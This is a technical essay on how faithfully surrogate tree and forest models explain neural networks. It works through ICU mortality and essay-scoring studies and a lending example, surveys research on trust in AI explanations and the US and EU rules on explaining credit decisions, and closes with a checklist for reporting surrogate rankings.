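Base excess measures surplus alkali in the blood, and the PF ratio is blood oxygen divided by the share of oxygen in the inhaled gas.

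Liu and colleagues say that the score is "not about how the feature is actually used in the model". But they also say that plots of the trees' predictions give deeper insight into the deep models' results, and that doctors corroborated the findings. Doctors can confirm that acidic blood is a bad sign, but this doesn't show that the network uses pH, because trees that had learned only the real outcomes could give the same answer.

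The patent proposes using the trees to make predictions for new patients. A hospital that did this could read the ranking as a description of the model it was using, so fidelity to the network would no longer matter. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* (2026) trains boosted trees on patient outcomes without a network. In both cases, the tree importance scores would still have their known biases. *Demystifying the Black Box*, a 2022 review, lists the work by Che and colleagues among interpretable models for critical care, with feature importance as one of its techniques.

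### Accuracy in place of fidelity

Neither version of the intensive-care study reports how closely the trees copied the network. Both use the AUC to compare how well the models predicted the real outcomes. For deaths, this is the chance that a child who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived. In the later version, the best network had an AUC of 0.781, the best surrogate 0.790, and the trees trained on actual deaths 0.720.

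Similar AUCs are weak evidence that a surrogate closely copies its network. Two models can each have an AUC of 0.79 while their scores correlate at only 0.17, if their errors are unrelated and their scores follow bell curves of equal spread among the children who died and those who survived. The surrogate was surely much closer to its network than that, since it learned from the network's outputs. Its advantage over the trees trained on actual deaths also suggests that it picked up something from the network. But these figures are not enough to tell whether its R² was 0.5 or 0.95.

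Two features of the design also pulled the surrogate towards the real outcomes. Liu and colleagues stopped adding trees according to the AUC on validation patients, and they seem to have applied this rule to the surrogates too, which favours trees that predict deaths well over trees that match the network. Liu and colleagues also note that the network's outputs were usually close to the recorded outcomes. A surrogate could therefore reproduce much of its target by learning which children died, about 64 of the roughly 318 in each training set under five-fold cross-validation.

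Measuring fidelity would have taken almost no work, because the researchers already had the outputs of both models.

### Distortions in the intensive-care scores

The bias towards many-valued features can affect rankings when a table mixes yes-or-no diagnoses with continuous blood measurements. In the ranking for deaths, the static features made up about a quarter of the inputs but received only 7 percent of the importance. The network may have hardly used them, but the bias would also produce a low share. Neither study checked for this by adding random columns or using a corrected score.

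One network in the original study would allow a better test. It was an LSTM, which processes readings in time order, and it received only the daily measurements. An analyst could fit trees to its outputs using both the daily measurements and the static features, such as diagnoses. Any importance the trees gave to a diagnosis would be an error, because the network never received it. Unlike random columns, the diagnoses have realistic correlations with the measurements, so this would test for substitution as well as luck. Che and colleagues did compare accuracy without the static features, but that shows how useful those features are for predicting outcomes, not how much a network relies on them.

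The software probably made the scores less reliable. Che and colleagues used scikit-learn, which until version 0.20, released in 2018, rescaled each boosted tree's scores to add up to 1 before averaging them, so late trees counted as much as early ones. At the default learning rate of 0.1, if every tree fits its target perfectly, the twentieth tree has only about 2 percent of the original squared error left to fit. What remains by then is often noise, and fitting noise favours features with many possible splits. This may partly explain why the importance was spread so thinly. The top feature had less than 5 percent of it, and it took 41 features to reach 80 percent.

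Many of the measurements are also calculated from one another. The oxygenation index, for example, is 100 times mean airway pressure divided by the PF ratio. If the "change in PF ratio" on day 1 is the change since day 0, three of the surrogate's top five features determine that day's oxygenation index. The index appears near the top of the heaviest-weighted tree for deaths but isn't among those five features. The ranking therefore can't show whether the network relies on the index or on the measurements used to calculate it.

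Grouping related features would change the order. Base excess ranks first individually, but the three oxygenation and airway features in the top five have a combined score of 0.106, compared with 0.082 for base excess and pH together. These totals leave out lower-ranked features, so the full group scores could differ.

The totals for each day are probably the most credible part of the ranking, because each day has much the same measurements and the bias towards features with many values should therefore affect the days about equally. Liu and colleagues found that the first two days accounted for 55 percent of the importance in the surrogate, compared with 46 percent in the trees trained on actual deaths. But a reading on one day can still substitute for the same reading on the next, and the nine-point difference might shrink or disappear with another set of patients.

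The researchers ran five-fold cross-validation five times, fitting each model 25 times, so they could have reported how often each feature reached the top five. First and second place were only 0.0002 apart before rounding, so I expect the order to change between fits.

They could also have tested the network directly by changing its input measurements. Changing pH alone would poorly represent acidic blood, because base excess is normally calculated from pH and carbon dioxide. Changing pH, base excess and carbon dioxide together, and then the oxygenation measurements together, would show which group the network relies on more.

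### Forests fitted to essay-scoring networks

Hemenway and Wolfe made fidelity their first step. For each of three writing prompts, they used about 12,700 school essays to train two DeBERTa networks, which take text as input, with one network for each of two traits. *Expression* covers matters such as development, organisation and style, and *Conventions* covers grammar, mechanics and usage. The researchers built these six networks for the study and did not use them to grade students.

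For each network, the researchers tried four ways of reproducing its scores from 61 measured properties of the essays. Averaging the properties into six broad categories and fitting a linear formula gave an R² of 0.33 to 0.57. Random forests that used the individual properties reached 0.81 to 0.95 on essays held out from training. The researchers therefore based their ranking on the forests, although the six categories would have been easier to discuss.

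This is much better evidence than a similar AUC. But with an R² of 0.81, the typical error is still 0.44 standard deviations of the network's scores, and with an R² of 0.95 it is 0.22. A network could respond to something that none of the 61 properties measures, and much of that response could fit within this error.

The researchers ranked the properties by their average absolute SHAP value, using the marginal version, which breaks correlations by giving the forest combinations of property values from different essays. With a credit network, an analyst could run the network on such combinations to check whether the surrogate still matches it. That check is impossible here because the essay-scoring network needs text, and there may be no text with those 61 values.

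*Cohesion strength* ranked first for all six networks. It combines the overlap in vocabulary between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. A result this consistent is unlikely to be an accident of one forest's random seed. But all six forests used the same definitions, so any advantage built into the measure would appear in all six rankings.

One such advantage is that cohesion strength depends partly on essay length. Another leading feature, *response completeness*, also depends on the number of sentences but stops rising at five, while cohesion strength continues to vary with length. Cohesion strength could therefore rank first because longer essays get higher scores, even if the network doesn't rely on how much vocabulary neighbouring sentences share.

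### The low match with the Conventions rubric

Hemenway and Wolfe then compared the rankings with the scoring rubrics. For each network, they took the 15 most important properties and calculated how much of their combined importance belonged to properties that one researcher had linked to the rubric. The result was 90 to 95 percent for Expression but only 12 to 18 percent for Conventions. They offer three explanations for the low figure:

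- The networks may really rely partly on broad qualities, such as cohesion and completeness, that tend to accompany correct grammar.
- The measures of grammar and mechanics may be too crude. The grammar count, for instance, checks only some patterns of agreement between subject and verb.
- The researcher's links between properties and the rubric may be incomplete.

They say that their data cannot distinguish these explanations, and that the low figure doesn't show that the networks are invalid. This seems right. The crude measures are a particularly serious problem, because a forest that cannot detect most errors has to rely on features that correlate with them. If careful writers also write longer essays, the forest can use length as a substitute even when the network responds to the errors themselves.

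The contrast between the two traits is also weaker than it looks from the percentages. Within each prompt, the Expression and Conventions forests shared 75 to 90 percent of their 20 most important properties. Cohesion strength led both rankings, but it counted as a match for Expression and apparently not for Conventions, so part of the difference comes from the rubric links. Scoring the Conventions rankings with the Expression links would be a simple check. If the result were near 90 percent, the high Expression figure would be little evidence about Expression in particular.

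### Importance that moves between a composite and its components

Hemenway and Wolfe also warn about correlated features in general. They write that composites redistribute information already present in their components, and that SHAP scores do not give a unique causal breakdown. They do not list feature correlation among their explanations for the low Conventions figure, but it could have contributed.

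Suppose a network's score is the sum of two unrelated measurements, grammar and length, each standard normal. The feature table also contains a composite equal to their sum. The researcher has linked only grammar to the rubric. These three surrogates match the network's score exactly on every real essay.

| Surrogate | Grammar | Length | Composite | Share linked to the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
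| Grammar + length | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 50% |
| Half of each version | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 29% |
| Composite only | 0 | 0 | 1.13 | 0% |

The middle columns give average absolute SHAP values. The match with the rubric falls from 50 percent to zero even though the network and the surrogate's predictions on real essays stay the same. Trees will tend towards the result in the last row, just as boosting favoured disposable income over income and debts in the earlier example. Asking whether the network relies on the composite *instead of* its components also makes little sense, since the composite cannot change while both components stay fixed.

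How much this affected the real figure depends on the formulas. Cohesion strength contains no grammar measure, so it could take importance from grammar only through correlation. Shared ingredients could matter more for the part of the Conventions rubric on control of complex sentences. *Analytical sophistication*, for example, combines vocabulary measures with a measure of sentence complexity, so it could take importance from other complexity measures that the researcher had linked to Conventions.

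### Tests that would separate the explanations

Grouped scores would show whether importance had moved within a family of related properties. The analyst should add the group's SHAP values within each essay, then average the absolute values of those sums across essays. In the example, this gives 1.13 for all three surrogates, whereas adding the published averages would give 1.60, 1.36 and 1.13.

Hemenway and Wolfe already grouped their properties by correlation for one of the approaches they rejected, so they could reuse those groups. Grouping by formula would be safer, because a composite can be in a different correlation group from a property used to calculate it. But several composites use sentence count, so a group could become too large to be informative about the rubric.

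Another test is to refit the forests without the composites. Since the composites are calculated from simpler measurements, fidelity should fall only to the extent that the trees have trouble reconstructing them. If sentence count then ranked first, that would support the suspicion about length. If the match with the Conventions rubric rose sharply, the composites had been hiding some of the importance of grammar or sentence control. The forests received all 61 properties, but for a factor analysis the researchers first removed one of each pair correlated above 0.90. The researchers could also refit the forests on that reduced set.

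Neither test can help with errors that no property measures. For those, the analyst has to edit the essays. One could take 500 essays, add spelling and agreement errors without changing the length or the ideas, and run the Conventions network again. The analyst should also recalculate the 61 properties and run the forest on them. Comparing the two changes would help separate the explanations:

| Network's score | Forest's prediction | Likely reason for the low figure |
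|---|---|---|
| Hardly changes | Hardly changes | The network relies mainly on broader qualities |
| Falls clearly | Hardly changes | The measures miss the errors, or the forest ignores them |
| Falls clearly | Falls clearly | The rubric links are incomplete, or composites took the credit |

Invented errors may differ from the ones students make, so it would be sensible to also correct the real errors in another set of essays and see whether the scores rise.

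Shuffling an essay's sentences would test cohesion strength, because it changes the overlap between neighbouring sentences but leaves the number of sentences, the vocabulary and the grammar within each sentence almost unchanged. If the network's score hardly changed, the overlap could not be why cohesion strength ranked first, and length would become the most likely explanation. A large fall in the score would be harder to interpret, because shuffling also destroys the argument.

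## What auditors conclude from a wrong ranking

An auditor who trusts a wrong ranking may see a low rank and clear a feature that the network uses, which is *false reassurance*, or see a high rank and object to a feature that the network ignores, which is a *false alarm*. The simulations by Cickovic and Serafino produced both kinds of misranking.

### One lender and two mistakes

Suppose a lender's network estimates default risk from three features. Each extra standard deviation of neighbourhood income (the average income in the applicant's postcode) lowers the estimate by 1 point, while one of debt ratio raises it by 0.7 and one of loan length raises it by 0.5. The network also receives the value of the applicant's home, which has no effect on the estimate. Home value has a correlation of 0.9 with neighbourhood income, and no other pair of features is correlated.

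The auditor wants to know whether an applicant's address affects the estimate, because people from one ethnic minority tend to live in poorer neighbourhoods. The table gives permutation scores for the network and for three analyses the lender might submit.

| Feature | Network itself | Exact copy, conditional score | Surrogate that blends the correlated pair | Surrogate without neighbourhood income |
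|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood income | 2.00 | 0.38 | 0.55 | Not listed |
| Debt ratio | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Loan length | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Home value | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.62 |
| Fidelity (R²) | | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The case in the last column could easily arise by accident. Analysts often drop one feature from each closely correlated pair to simplify a dataset, and here the analyst happened to drop the one the network uses.

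Neighbourhood income should rank first. It falls to second when the surrogate gives half of its weight to home value, and to third under the conditional score, even though the surrogate is an exact copy. An auditor who examines only the top two features would miss it in the conditional ranking and could not find it at all in the last ranking. The auditor would then report that address plays little part, and the lender would keep using the network. This mistake harms applicants from poor neighbourhoods through refusals and higher interest rates. If minority applicants live in neighbourhoods that are 0.8 standard deviations poorer on average but are otherwise similar, the network raises their estimates by 0.8 points on average.

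The last surrogate also causes a false alarm by ranking home value first. The auditor might tell the lender to stop using home value. The lender would then pay to retrain and revalidate the network, which would make much the same decisions as before. The neighbourhood effect would remain, though the lender and auditor might both believe they had dealt with the problem.

False reassurance is likely to last longer than a false alarm. A lender has good reason to dispute a false alarm and can do so in an afternoon, by swapping home values among a few hundred applicants and showing that the network's estimates don't change. Nobody at the lender has the same reason to dispute a reassuring ranking, and the affected applicants never see it. This is a good argument for testing sensitive features on the network wherever the surrogate ranks them.

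### How people respond to misleading explanations

Explanations tend to make people less sceptical, and so less likely to catch these mistakes. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a review, describes an earlier experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign of competence rather than judging each one on its content. When the AI's predictions were wrong, people did best with the kinds of explanation they liked and trusted least. The review also describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led readers to defer to its recommendations even when those recommendations were wrong.

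In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI system's suggestion with an explanation, and could then change their choice. The table shows how often participants given a text explanation switched when the suggestion differed from their first choice.

| Participants | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
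| No prior experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Prior experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The explanations persuaded inexperienced participants without helping them tell good advice from bad. Experienced participants were better at this, which is encouraging because auditors are more like them. But bar charts misled the experienced group most often, in 59.0 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong. Analysts usually present feature rankings as bar charts too, although those rankings describe a whole model and the charts here each explained one suggestion.

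*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures *false trust*, the share of answers that people accept as correct but that are wrong. The measure suits audits well, where the equivalent is the share of approved networks that should have failed. Applying it to the switching rates above shows how little the explanations helped. If the AI was wrong in half of the disputed cases, false trust would be 50 percent for somebody who always switched, 49 percent for the inexperienced participants and 42 percent for the experienced ones.

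In the false-trust study, participants with a personal stake in being right judged whether a language model's answers were correct. They accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation it wrote afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave points both for and against the answer. A surrogate ranking could similarly list, beside each top feature, the correlated features that might have ranked in its place or whose importance the surrogate might have assigned to it.

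*Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of how people judge AI reasoning, cites evidence that attitudes towards AI predict error detection better than demographics do, and that favourable attitudes increase overreliance. An auditor who already likes the system may therefore be a poor choice to review its importance ranking.

These experiments tested advice on individual questions, and most of the explanations were text. They do not show how often a professional auditor would accept a wrong ranking of features. To find out, researchers could train networks that rely on known features, give auditors a correct ranking for half of the networks and a misleading one for the rest, and count the approvals. They could also let some auditors request tests on the network and see whether those given a plausible ranking still do so.

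### Credit refusals in the United States

When a US lender refuses an application, it must give the applicant the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. This standard is close to functional reliance, because a feature that predicts default but does not affect the score is not a reason for the refusal.

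The commentary accepts the method of identifying the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. Suppose an applicant's neighbourhood income is 1.5 standard deviations below average, home value is 1.2 below, debt ratio is 0.5 above and loan length is 1 above. Compared with an average applicant, the network adds 1.5 points for neighbourhood income, 0.5 for loan length and 0.35 for debt ratio. The surrogate without neighbourhood income would instead attribute 1.08 points to home value. A refusal notice based on this surrogate would seem to break the rule in two ways, by naming home value, which had no effect, and by omitting neighbourhood income, which was the main reason.

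This method needs a separate score for each factor, which most neural networks don't have because their features interact. The commentary also accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar. Marginal Shapley values are a natural candidate because they equal the figures above for a weighted sum when measured from the average applicant. Conditional Shapley values could give credit to home value.

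The commentary does not explain how a lender should show that its reasons are accurate. An endnote in the CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) said that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, and that creditors "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". It said this might not be possible for less interpretable models. The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Lenders must still give accurate reasons, but the circular's statement that they must check an explanation against the model is no longer in effect.

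A second change affects what an auditor can do after finding that address matters. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, reports that the main US credit discrimination regulation stopped recognising *disparate impact* on July 21, 2026. Under that doctrine, a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. The neighbourhood effect alone would therefore be a weaker basis for a complaint under this regulation, but the lender would still have to name neighbourhood income in its refusal notices.

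### Bank supervision and the EU AI Act

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US agencies in April 2026, covers conventional neural networks but not generative AI. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It mentions interpretability measures once, as a possible way to assess a model's design when evaluating the underlying theory is less practical. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it.

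An examiner could still make a good case for demanding evidence of fidelity. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical or other theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A tree surrogate seems to fit this definition, so a bank that depends on one should arguably validate it like any other model. Because validation should suit a model's purpose, the bank would need to test how well the surrogate describes the network, not how well it predicts defaults. But the guidance does not mention surrogates, so a bank could dispute this reading.

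The European Central Bank also wants banks that use machine learning in their internal models to make sure those models are adequately explainable, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes revised guide to internal models* (2025). This leaves open what counts as adequate.

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. The instructions must be correct and complete, report the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe what the system can do to help explain its output. The article does not require a separate figure for the accuracy of those explanations.

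*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. For systems classed as high-risk under the product rules in Annex I, the date is August 2, 2028. High-risk systems in use before the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. For those intended for public authorities, suppliers and users must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.

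People affected by a decision have a separate right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right covers most Annex III systems when a decision based on them has legal or similarly significant effects. The person is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The postponement does not cover this article, which has applied since August 2, 2026. It is less clear how much people can use it before December 2027, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the exemption for older systems both depend on the later dates.

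BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a European consumer group's position paper, argues that these explanations should let people recognise a violation of their rights and challenge the decision. A notice citing home value wouldn't do that, since the applicant would have no reason to suspect that address mattered. But Article 86 doesn't require the lender to check whether the explanation matches the model.

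None of these rules expressly requires evidence that an explanation matches the model. The US rule on refusals comes closest because it requires the reasons to be accurate, and a lender that has never compared its explanation with the network will find it hard to defend the accuracy of those reasons. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, lists the lack of a reference truth among the limitations of current explanation methods. But a lender that can query its own network does have a reference for functional reliance.

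### An audit tool that uses a surrogate

Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, promotes a method called the *Surrogacy Efficacy Score*. In *Explaining Machine Learning Outputs*, a post on the company's website, Da Costa (2023) explains that the software fits an interpretable surrogate, such as a single decision tree, for the user to inspect. Da Costa recommends the method for areas such as finance, healthcare and regulatory compliance, and writes that it lets stakeholders trust the model's predictions.

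The post sets no minimum for the tree's fidelity and does not warn that correlated features can substitute for each other in the surrogate. The method might still work well in the lending example. A single tree that can choose any feature would split first on neighbourhood income, which correlates more strongly with the network's output (0.76) than home value does (0.68). The tree would be wrong if somebody had already removed neighbourhood income, and a composite feature, like disposable income in the earlier example, could also make it wrong.

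Such tools are quick to use and need little access. An auditor with only a log of 10,000 past applications and risk estimates can fit a tree in minutes. This matters most when a vendor won't let outsiders run its network, or in cases like the essay-scoring networks. Refitting the surrogate without each correlated feature in turn also needs only the log. In the lending example, fidelity could still approach 1 without home value but could not exceed 0.89 without neighbourhood income. This is useful evidence that the network relies on neighbourhood income.

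A wrong ranking can still be useful if it leads an auditor to ask the right question. An auditor who sees home value ranked first might ask the lender to swap home values between applicants. If the estimates don't change, the obvious next step is to test the features that correlate with home value, starting with neighbourhood income.

This depends on the auditor treating the ranking as a hypothesis to test. The experiments on trust suggest that many people will simply accept it, especially under a name like "efficacy score". Da Costa's own post describes permutation importance as suitable for neural networks. A user who can run the network could therefore apply that method to it directly, and use the surrogate only to suggest which correlated features to test together.

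A firm can also produce misleading explanations on purpose, so an auditor should not rely only on a ranking that the audited firm prepared.

### What a reported ranking should state

An auditor can judge a surrogate ranking only if the report gives enough detail to check both the surrogate and the score. In the lending example, a list of dropped features would have exposed the last surrogate's main fault, and a test on the network would have exposed the errors in all three rankings. A complete report should state:

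1. Whether the ranking is meant to show functional reliance, unique contribution or association with real outcomes, and which decision it will support.
2. Which version of the network the analyst examined, and whether the surrogate copied its decisions, probabilities or log-odds.
3. Every feature the network received and every feature the surrogate received, including any that the analyst dropped, combined or recalculated.
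4. The strongest correlations of each top-ranked or sensitive feature, and any features that share a formula.
5. How many cases the analyst used, where they came from, which ones were constructed, and how the analyst kept related cases from appearing in both training and test data.
6. The type of surrogate and its settings, especially how many features it could choose from at each split.
7. Fidelity on fresh real cases, on the changed cases used for scoring, and in each group to which the conclusions will apply.
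8. The exact importance score, including whether it measures error against the network's outputs or only changes in the surrogate's own output, and how the analyst chose replacement values.
9. The scores themselves as well as the ranks, with their variation across random seeds and fresh samples, and group scores for closely correlated features.
10. The scores of random columns with similar numbers of distinct values, and the result of any trial on a network with a known dependence.
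11. What happened when the analyst changed the top-ranked features, the sensitive features and their close correlates in the network itself, with the number of cases and the size of change that the analyst had decided in advance would matter.
12. If nobody could run those tests, the reason, and which correlated features the ranking therefore cannot tell apart.
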